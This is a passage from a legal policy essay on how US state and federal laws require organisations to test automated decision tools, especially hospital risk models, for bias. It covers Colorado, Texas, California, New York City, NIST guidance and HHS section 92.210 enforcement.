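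The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the presumption and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, organisations that use automated tools to influence important decisions must tell people beforehand, explain bad outcomes within 30 days, keep records for three years and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Compliance is no defence under any other law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the xAI case could still delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date.

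Notices and reviews are easier to specify than care, which is presumably one reason people favor them, but they are poor at finding bias that affects a whole group. The Harvard chapter argues that appeals in general can correct one decision but do little about a flaw that runs through all of them. A patient whom the risk model passed over would have no reason to appeal, because she would not know that being sicker than the average patient with her score could indicate a problem.

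Most of the new act does not apply to hospitals. Health care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA have to give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", and a fuller explanation if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance. One part that does seem to apply to them covers lawsuits under Colorado's discrimination laws over decisions that a tool influenced. The court must divide fault between the tool's developer and its user, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Section 92.210 has no comparable provision.

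The argument over how detailed the rules should be has moved to the attorney general's regulations, which he must adopt by 1 January 2027. His October draft came with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise was not binding and asked for a delay of at least twelve months, or else a written enforcement policy with a chance to correct violations. Consumer groups including EPIC, a digital privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules instead. The Chamber's complaint is partly fair. A regulator's assurance that it will be sensible does little to help a small organisation set a budget, and OCR's promise to judge each case on its facts has the same defect.

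#### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, looks generous to organisations that test. A defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, through feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with a federal risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Unlike Colorado's repealed defence, this one does not say that the defendant must also fix the problem. (A separate provision bars the attorney general from suing anyone who cures a violation within 60 days of notice.)

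But the protection covers very little, because the act bans only intentional discrimination and says that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. The hospital with the risk model never meant to disadvantage anyone, so it has not broken the Texas act and does not need the safe harbour. A company that discriminates on purpose is unlikely to learn about it from a test. The act also presumes that everyone "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

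A safe harbour gives people a reason to test only if they would otherwise be liable for what the test might find. Texas kept its safe harbour but removed most of that liability, so the safe harbour gives people little reason to test.

#### California

California's employment regulations, by contrast, ban discrimination through automated systems but do not require anyone to run an audit. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives their start date as 1 October 2025. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the regulations as making "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant to any claim or defence. That evidence includes the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

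Courts can weigh an employer's testing as evidence, as negligence law does with custom and guidelines. An employer that never tested its tool cannot treat its ignorance as neutral, because the lack of testing is also evidence, and one that bought a quick audit and ignored the result gains nothing from it. The drawback is that employers learn only in court whether their testing was good enough.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | What bias testing earns |
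| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Repealed before it took effect | Reasonable care, with listed steps | A presumption of care, and a defence for curing what it finds |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Notices, records, human review | No special protection |
| Texas | In force | No intentional discrimination | Protection from liability for violations it finds |
| California, employment | In force | No discrimination through automated systems | Evidence for or against the employer |

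California's governor also approved a bill on outside assessors, Senate Bill 813, on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models, with requirements for their expertise. If these organisations learn to assess clinical tools well, a small hospital could rely on their work instead of its own. An early version of the bill, described by the law firm Pillsbury in April 2025, would have given certified AI developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Such a defence would be riskier, because it would give developers a reason to choose the most lenient assessor.

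### The NIST framework as a benchmark

Both Colorado's repealed act and the Texas act refer to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and applies to any industry. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

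For the hospital with the risk model, "govern" would mean naming who is responsible for the model and giving them authority to stop it. "Map" would mean writing down what the model is for, whom it affects and what it predicts. A hospital that did this carefully would have had to record that it wanted to find sick people but had bought a model that predicts spending. "Measure" would mean testing the model, including for bias, and recording the results. "Manage" would mean deciding which problems to deal with first and dealing with them.

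The framework is incomplete as a legal benchmark because it deliberately does not set a level of acceptable risk. It calls for organisations to evaluate bias but does not specify which groups to compare, how many patients to include or how big a difference matters. "Substantially complies" is therefore another standard for a court to apply, although a more structured one than "reasonable efforts".

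Texas names a companion document, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which NIST wrote for systems that produce content such as text and images. A model that scores patients is not such a system, so its user would do better to rely on the act's reference to "another" recognised framework. The act also refers to the "most recent version", which keeps the law up to date without a new vote but lets whoever edits the framework change the protection. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A legislature that uses an outside document as its test for discrimination should probably name a specific version, or at least say which parts it relies on.

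### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is much closer to a pure rule. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The city even specified the calculation. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

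Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

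New York City did not look very hard for violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The prescribed arithmetic can also mislead, as the cost-predicting algorithm shows. In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, about 12% of the patients were Black, but Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the algorithm automatically identified for extra care. It therefore selected roughly 4.3% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. On New York's measure, the impact ratio for white patients would be about 0.65, and the algorithm would have appeared to favour Black patients. It actually selected far too few of them, given how much sicker they were. A hospital that followed such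 a rule exactly would have paid for and published an audit that identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

A selection ratio makes some sense in hiring if one assumes that the groups are about equally qualified, but in medicine one can't assume that groups are equally ill. This difference is a reason not to copy New York's formula into health care, more than a reason not to prescribe audits at all.

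New York's experience partly supports the worry about box-ticking. But most of the law's failure came from weak enforcement and from letting employers decide whether it applied to them, and a vague standard would have had both problems. Clarity also helped in one way, because the law specified exactly what employers had to publish, which let students and auditors check hundreds of them remotely. Nobody could check a hospital's "reasonable efforts" this way, because they leave no trace visible from outside.

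The scope problem is likely to recur. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person who understands the output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Such review might improve decisions, but it is a weak reason to stop looking for bias, since doctors' review did little to correct the cost-predicting algorithm. Section 92.210 has a better scope because it covers any tool that supports a clinical decision, whoever makes the decision.

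### A safe harbour for hospitals

La Cava and colleagues propose an implementation guide for section 92.210 that would give hospitals legal protection as well as instructions, so those that followed it would have a clearer path to compliance. They also suggest that OCR might announce a safe harbour.

When OCR wrote the rule, it chose a flexible standard over fixed steps. Flexibility makes sense for the harder parts of an audit, because a triage flowchart and a language model need different comparisons. The case for it is much weaker for simple parts, such as listing the hospital's tools. Every hospital needs that list, and none gains anything from having to work out whether the law requires it.

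OCR rejected a proposed safe harbour because it considered each covered entity responsible for its own compliance. This was a good reason to reject that proposal, which would have rewarded hospitals for trusting vendors' instructions. A safe harbour could instead reward hospitals for checking their tools.

The law limits what OCR could promise. La Cava and colleagues question how far courts would defer to its reading of the law after recent changes in administrative law. The main change is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Patients may also be able to sue under Section 1557 themselves, and a promise about how OCR will use its own powers would not stop them. The promise might not last either, because a later administration can revise guidance without the formal process that a regulation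 requires. For reliable protection, a hospital would need OCR to amend the regulation, which took nearly two years last time.

A limited version would be easier than it sounds, because section 92.210 bans discrimination in paragraph (a) and requires reasonable efforts separately in (b) and (c). OCR could presume that a hospital had made reasonable efforts if it had taken the listed steps, and leave the ban unchanged. A hospital that followed the guide and still used a discriminatory tool would have to stop using the tool or change it, but OCR would not treat the hospital as careless. Hospitals would not get the complete immunity that some commenters wanted, but they could justify what they budgeted for the listed steps.

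The presumption should be rebuttable, as Colorado's was, and a specific warning should be enough to rebut it. Otherwise the insurer that filed away its vendor's letter could defend itself by pointing to a completed checklist. The presumption should also depend on what the hospital's testing found and how the hospital responded, as in California, not just on whether an audit took place. These conditions make the protection less certain, but that seems fair, because a hospital that found a problem and did nothing about it should not be confident that it is protected from liability.

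Kaplow's argument suggests which parts of the duty to list as steps and which to leave to the standard. Some tasks are much the same at every hospital, and new technology will not change them quickly: keeping an inventory, asking vendors what a model predicts, checking published lists of race-adjusted formulas and recording the reasons for a decision. OCR could write rules for these once, so that thousands of hospitals don't have to guess. The choice of which groups to compare, what outcome to measure them against and how large a difference to tolerate depends on the tool, and a fixed formula can go as badly wrong as New York's would have. For these choices, OCR would do better to publish worked examples and the facts of the cases it settles, and update them as the tools change.

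## Who can enforce the duty, and what has changed since 2025

A clearer rule would help hospitals that already want to comply with section 92.210. Others will comply only if they believe someone might enforce it. The three main possible enforcers are OCR, a patient suing under Section 1557, and an injured patient suing for negligence.

| | OCR | Patient under Section 1557 | Patient in negligence |
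| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must prove | Discrimination, or too little effort | Discrimination, and for race usually intent | Duty, breach, causation and damage |
| Can act on poor effort alone? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Can obtain | Agreed changes, repair of past decisions, in theory an end to federal funding | Court orders, compensation for financial loss | Compensation, including for pain and suffering |
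| Main obstacle | Its own priorities | Proving intent | Proving causation |

So if a hospital has never checked its tools, and nobody knows whether they have hurt anyone, OCR is probably the only one of the three that can act.

### What OCR can do

Patients normally have 180 days to complain to OCR, although OCR can extend the deadline. The complaint process is little use to the patient in the opening case, because nobody tells her that a model passed her over. OCR can also open a compliance review without a complaint.

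When OCR finds a violation, it first seeks a voluntary agreement. If that fails, it can refer the case to the Justice Department or move to cut off the hospital's federal money. A cutoff requires a hearing, the HHS Secretary's approval and a report to Congress. OCR hardly ever cuts off funding, because a hospital that lost its Medicare payments might close, and its patients would suffer most.

More usefully, the regulation in the eCFR also lets OCR's director require a hospital to overcome the effects of past discrimination, including for people who would have been in a programme had they not been discriminated against. OCR could therefore tell the hospital with the risk model to find the Black patients the model passed over and offer them a nurse, much as the transplant network made kidney programmes search their old records. If another recipient of federal money controls the hospital, OCR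 can require that organisation to act too.

However, this power depends on a finding that the hospital "has discriminated against an individual". A hospital that breached only paragraph (b) or (c) may not have discriminated against anyone. OCR could still insist that the hospital start looking, but it is not obvious that this provision would let OCR make the hospital repair anything.

### The pandemic triage cases

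OCR's best results with decision tools came in 2020 and 2021, when it investigated complaints about states' plans for rationing ventilators and intensive care. The National Law Review traces OCR's interest in decision tools to these plans and describes them as using AI, but the plans that OCR challenged were mostly written protocols.

Alabama's 2010 plan listed severe intellectual disability and dementia among the reasons a patient might not get a ventilator. Disability groups complained in March 2020, and OCR announced on 8 April that the state had withdrawn it. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines the same month.

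Part of the problem in Tennessee and Utah was that both plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a clinical score from 0 to 24 that adds up signs of organ failure. One component depends on how well the patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves. A woman who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy scores worse on that component, so she looks closer to death than she is. Under the agreements with OCR, doctors could keep using the score but had to make allowances for disabilities like hers.

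This was the kind of mitigation paragraph (c) now requires, and six states changed their plans without OCR cutting off anyone's funding. But conditions were unusually good because the plans were public, the worst passages were openly discriminatory, and organised groups read them and complained. None of this is true of a commercial risk model. OCR also relied on the existing bans on disability and age discrimination, so it never had to decide how much effort would have been enough.

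### OCR's record since May 2025

OCR does not appear to have announced any action against a decision tool under section 92.210 since the two duties of effort took effect. Its HHS news page lists ten press releases between 19 March and 29 July 2026, none of them about a decision tool. Three announce ransomware settlements, and the others cover matters such as religious conscience, disability rights and website accessibility. OCR chose to define the standard case by case, so it stays undefined without published cases. OCR may have settled complaints without announcing them, but those settlements would not show other hospitals which efforts are reasonable.

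There were early signs that enforcement would be a low priority. Just before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that HHS's intentions had become less clear after the department removed several online compliance resources and reorganised. In January 2026, HHS withdrew a group of OCR guidance documents that no longer represented the administration's views, though the January 2025 letter on AI was apparently not among them.

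OCR still enforces Section 1557 itself, but for purposes other than finding biased software. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that an OCR investigation had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions to Duke's medical school. The regulation covers medical schools because it counts the education of health professionals as a health programme.

### The retreat from disparate impact

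The law firm DLA Piper (April 2024) suggested that the rule's "know or should know" language might let OCR investigate tools for implicit bias as well as explicit race terms. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in a Justice Department rule on GovInfo). In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close every pending charge that rested on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

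HHS followed with a final rule that took effect on 24 July 2026. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS issued it without notice and comment and said it would have started on these changes even without the executive order. The rule removed three kinds of provision from HHS's Title VI regulations:

- a ban on criteria or methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect by race, colour or national origin
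- a requirement that organisations which had discriminated take affirmative action to overcome the effects
- permission to give race special consideration in order to reach groups that a programme was not adequately serving

#### What this changes for section 92.210

LeadingAge describes the changes as limited to Title VI, and HHS did not amend the text of the Section 1557 regulation. But that regulation uses parts of the Title VI regulations in two places.

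Under section 92.3, Section 1557 cannot protect people less than Title VI and its regulations do. Removing the ban on discriminatory effects from those regulations lowered that minimum for race, colour and national origin. Section 92.101, the general ban on discrimination, also requires recipients to obey the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations. The ban on discriminatory effects was one of those prohibitions, so deleting it seems to have automatically removed it from Section 1557 too.

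Paragraph (b) of section 92.210 is unaffected, because a hospital can list which tools use race without anyone deciding what counts as discrimination. Paragraph (c) still requires efforts to reduce "the risk of discrimination", but OCR now probably reads that phrase more narrowly for race, which affects some tools much more than others.

| Tool | Likely position with OCR since July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
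| Race is an input, as in the old kidney equation | Still covered, since the formula treats patients differently by race |
| No race input, but worse for Black patients | OCR would look for evidence of intent |
| Neutral on its face, but worse for disabled patients | Still open to challenge over its effects |
| Separate thresholds by race, meant to help Black patients | At greater risk than before |

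The disability row differs because HHS's section 504 regulations separately ban methods with discriminatory effects, and the July rule did not change that ban. OCR can therefore more easily pursue an insurer whose model wrongly cuts off rehabilitation for disabled patients than one whose model does the same to Black patients.

The hospital with the risk model is in the second row. It never meant to disadvantage anyone, and even an audit that revealed the bias would not by itself prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. But HHS still accepts statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent, so a hospital that found the bias and kept the model without a good reason would risk being found to have discriminated intentionally.

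OCR can also still order repairs, because that power comes from section 92.6 of the Section 1557 regulation. The same section still allows hospitals to take voluntary steps for groups with limited access, as long as those steps are "nondiscriminatory".

#### Whether the retreat makes sense for tools

HHS's main argument is that disparate-impact liability "encourages and, in some cases, requires" organisations to use race deliberately to even out results (quoted in Brossi and Crossan, 2026, *Holland & Knight Health Dose*). That is a fair worry about some fixes, such as setting a different threshold for each race. But it is a weak objection to the best fix for the hospital's model, which is to predict illness instead of cost, because that change ranks patients by how sick they are and the hospital can apply it without knowing their race.

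The National Health Law Program argued in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that the Justice Department's version "creates a profound enforcement gap". This seems right for decision tools. Hardly anyone builds a clinical model to harm a racial group, so a test of intent misses most of the problem.

#### Challenges to the 2024 rule

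The Mississippi ruling on gender identity, *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, left section 92.210 in place. The eCFR text also contains a severability clause, so the remaining provisions would stand if a court struck down more of the rule.

HHS could also amend section 92.210. The department issued the Title VI rule without asking for comments and put it into effect immediately, so hospitals might get little warning of a change.

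### Patients who sue under Section 1557

Section 1557 gives patients the enforcement mechanisms of the four older civil rights statutes. Courts have generally accepted that this includes a right to sue, but have disagreed about what a patient must prove. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota suggested that Congress wanted a single standard for every kind of discrimination, but most later courts have applied the standard of the older statute that covers the trait in question.

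For race discrimination, the relevant statute is Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact, even though agencies' regulations banned it at the time. Private plaintiffs had therefore mostly lost this claim 25 years before HHS's 2026 rule, which mainly ended the agency's ability to pursue it on their behalf.

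Plaintiffs avoid this difficulty when a tool uses race as an explicit input, as in the kidney lawsuits. A laboratory that still uses a race-specific lung equation could face a similar claim, although it would try to justify the equation on medical grounds.

Disabled patients have broader grounds to sue. Under Section 504, courts ask whether a neutral practice denies disabled people meaningful access to a benefit. In *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that test under Section 1557. Patients with HIV had to get their drugs by post or from a CVS shop to receive full insurance benefits, which cut them off from pharmacists who knew their cases. The court let their disability claim proceed even though other people who took specialty drugs faced the same terms. A disabled patient could similarly argue that an insurer's model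 denies her meaningful access to rehabilitation.

#### Suing over a failure of effort alone

A patient who instead sued the hospital only for never checking its tools would probably lose, for two reasons.

One obstacle to private lawsuits is that the duties in paragraphs (b) and (c) appear only in the regulation. The Court in *Sandoval* reasoned that a regulation can apply a right that Congress created, but cannot create a new right to sue. Congress banned discrimination but did not mention searching for it. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view of Title IX in *Gebser v. Lago Vista Independent School District* (1998), where a school district had broken a federal regulation by not setting up a procedure for harassment complaints. The Court said the government could enforce that requirement, but the Court had never allowed damages for breaking an administrative rule of this kind. A duty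 to look for biased tools is quite similar to a duty to set up a complaints procedure.

The other reason is that federal courts hear only cases brought by people who have suffered a concrete injury. If the hospital never checked a tool that turns out to be harmless, nobody has suffered such an injury.

A lack of effort can still matter as evidence in a case about actual discrimination. It might undermine a hospital's claim that it had considered the alternatives and had a medical reason to keep a race term. But if the tool is neutral, the lack of effort helps the hospital, because a hospital that never looked will say it could not have intended an effect it did not know about.

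#### What a successful patient gets

A court can order the hospital to stop using the tool or change it, but damages are harder to get. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out emotional distress damages under Section 1557 and similar funding statutes, and an earlier decision had ruled out punitive damages under the same kind of law. A patient who was passed over when the hospital assigned nurses could recover her extra medical bills if she could prove them, but not damages for humiliation. Few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the proceeds unless they could bring it for a large group.

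### Patients who sue for negligence

A patient suing for negligence does not have to prove intent or a difference between groups, so a white patient harmed by an unchecked model can sue on the same terms as a Black patient. Either patient can also claim for pain and suffering, though some states cap the amount, and may be able to sue the vendor for selling a defective product.

Expert evidence and causation remain the main obstacles. Overlooked referrals to care programmes also tend to do a little harm to many people, so they are poorly suited to lawsuits in which each claimant has to prove her own injury.

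The one advantage of a lawsuit over the other routes is that, once a judge lets it proceed, the patient's lawyers can demand internal documents, including emails from the vendor and the minutes of whichever committee approved the model. The insurer that filed away its vendor's warning would have to hand it over.

### The lawsuits over insurers' algorithms and oximeters

The best-known cases over biased or carelessly used tools do not rely on section 92.210. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a model called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. They allege that the company stopped paying for care when the estimated time ran out, regardless of what the patients' doctors thought.

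The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals strongly suggest that most of the appealed denials were wrong, but they don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

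In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because Medicare law displaced them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and bad faith. The insurer's documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The next month a federal judge in California let part of a suit against Cigna proceed, over a system that allegedly let doctors reject insurance claims in batches without opening the files.

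Plaintiffs in these suits avoid the hardest parts of discrimination law, because they can prove a broken promise without proving intent or unequal treatment. For the same reason, the suits give insurers little incentive to look for bias. An insurer could address the complaint by having a doctor read every file, or by rewriting the promise, without learning whether its model makes more mistakes about Black or disabled patients.

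Suits over pulse oximeters have relied mainly on consumer law. Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, sued manufacturers and pharmacy chains in a California court to stop them selling oximeters without a warning that the devices can be less accurate on darker skin. A New York buyer who made a similar complaint about the Apple Watch's oxygen sensor lost in 2023. These cases are about what sellers tell buyers, and a new label would not affect a hospital that already knows about the flaw.

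Pressure on the FDA may have done more. In November 2023, 25 state attorneys general urged it to act on oximeters, and in January 2025 the agency proposed that makers test them on many more people across a wider range of skin tones. That should eventually give hospitals better devices, which efforts under section 92.210 could not do.

### State attorneys general and state law

The Section 1557 regulation allows states to give patients stronger protection. *State Law Alternatives for Medicaid Enforcement* (Schmidt, National Health Law Program, September 2026) describes how advocates have used state discrimination laws in health care. Some of these laws still cover disparate impact. California, for example, bans it in programmes that receive state money and lets individuals sue for a court order.

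A state attorney general can also ask questions that patients cannot. In August 2022, California's attorney general wrote to the heads of 30 hospitals and asked for a list of the commercial decision tools they used, the tools' purposes, and any steps taken to check them for racial bias. The request came nearly three years before the federal duty took effect and was close to an inspection under paragraph (b).

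States can take enforcement action against vendors too. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the summaries contained made-up information. The settlement requires the company to disclose how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises, and hospitals can use that information to decide whether to trust a tool.

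Relying on states makes protection depend on where a patient lives. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* (Landauer, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes this already happening with records of patients' housing, food and income, which some states protect more than others.

### Whether an unenforced duty still matters

A hospital's lawyers might reasonably conclude that the chance of an OCR investigation over an unaudited model is close to zero. In the invented example about ignorance, looking for bias was worthwhile only if that chance was above 13%. The duty can still affect what hospitals do, but mostly through people other than OCR.

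Malpractice lawyers, accreditors and malpractice insurers can press hospitals to check their tools without needing OCR's permission or taking a view on disparate impact. But their concern is whether tools work safely, so they may accept a test of overall accuracy that would miss the bias in the cost-predicting model.

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf over knowingly false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers. Organisations that apply for HHS money must give an assurance that they will comply with Section 1557 and its regulation, which includes section 92.210, so an employee who knew that her hospital had never made a list of its tools might try to sue under the Act. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the broken rule must matter to the government's decision to pay. The Court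 treated regular payment despite known violations as strong evidence that a rule does not matter, so the hospital's defence would get stronger the longer OCR ignored section 92.210.

The strongest reason for a cautious hospital to comply is probably that OCR's enforcement priorities could change. The duties have applied since 1 May 2025, whether or not anyone was checking, so OCR could later ask what a hospital did in 2026. A hospital that had not done the audit by then could not go back and run it.
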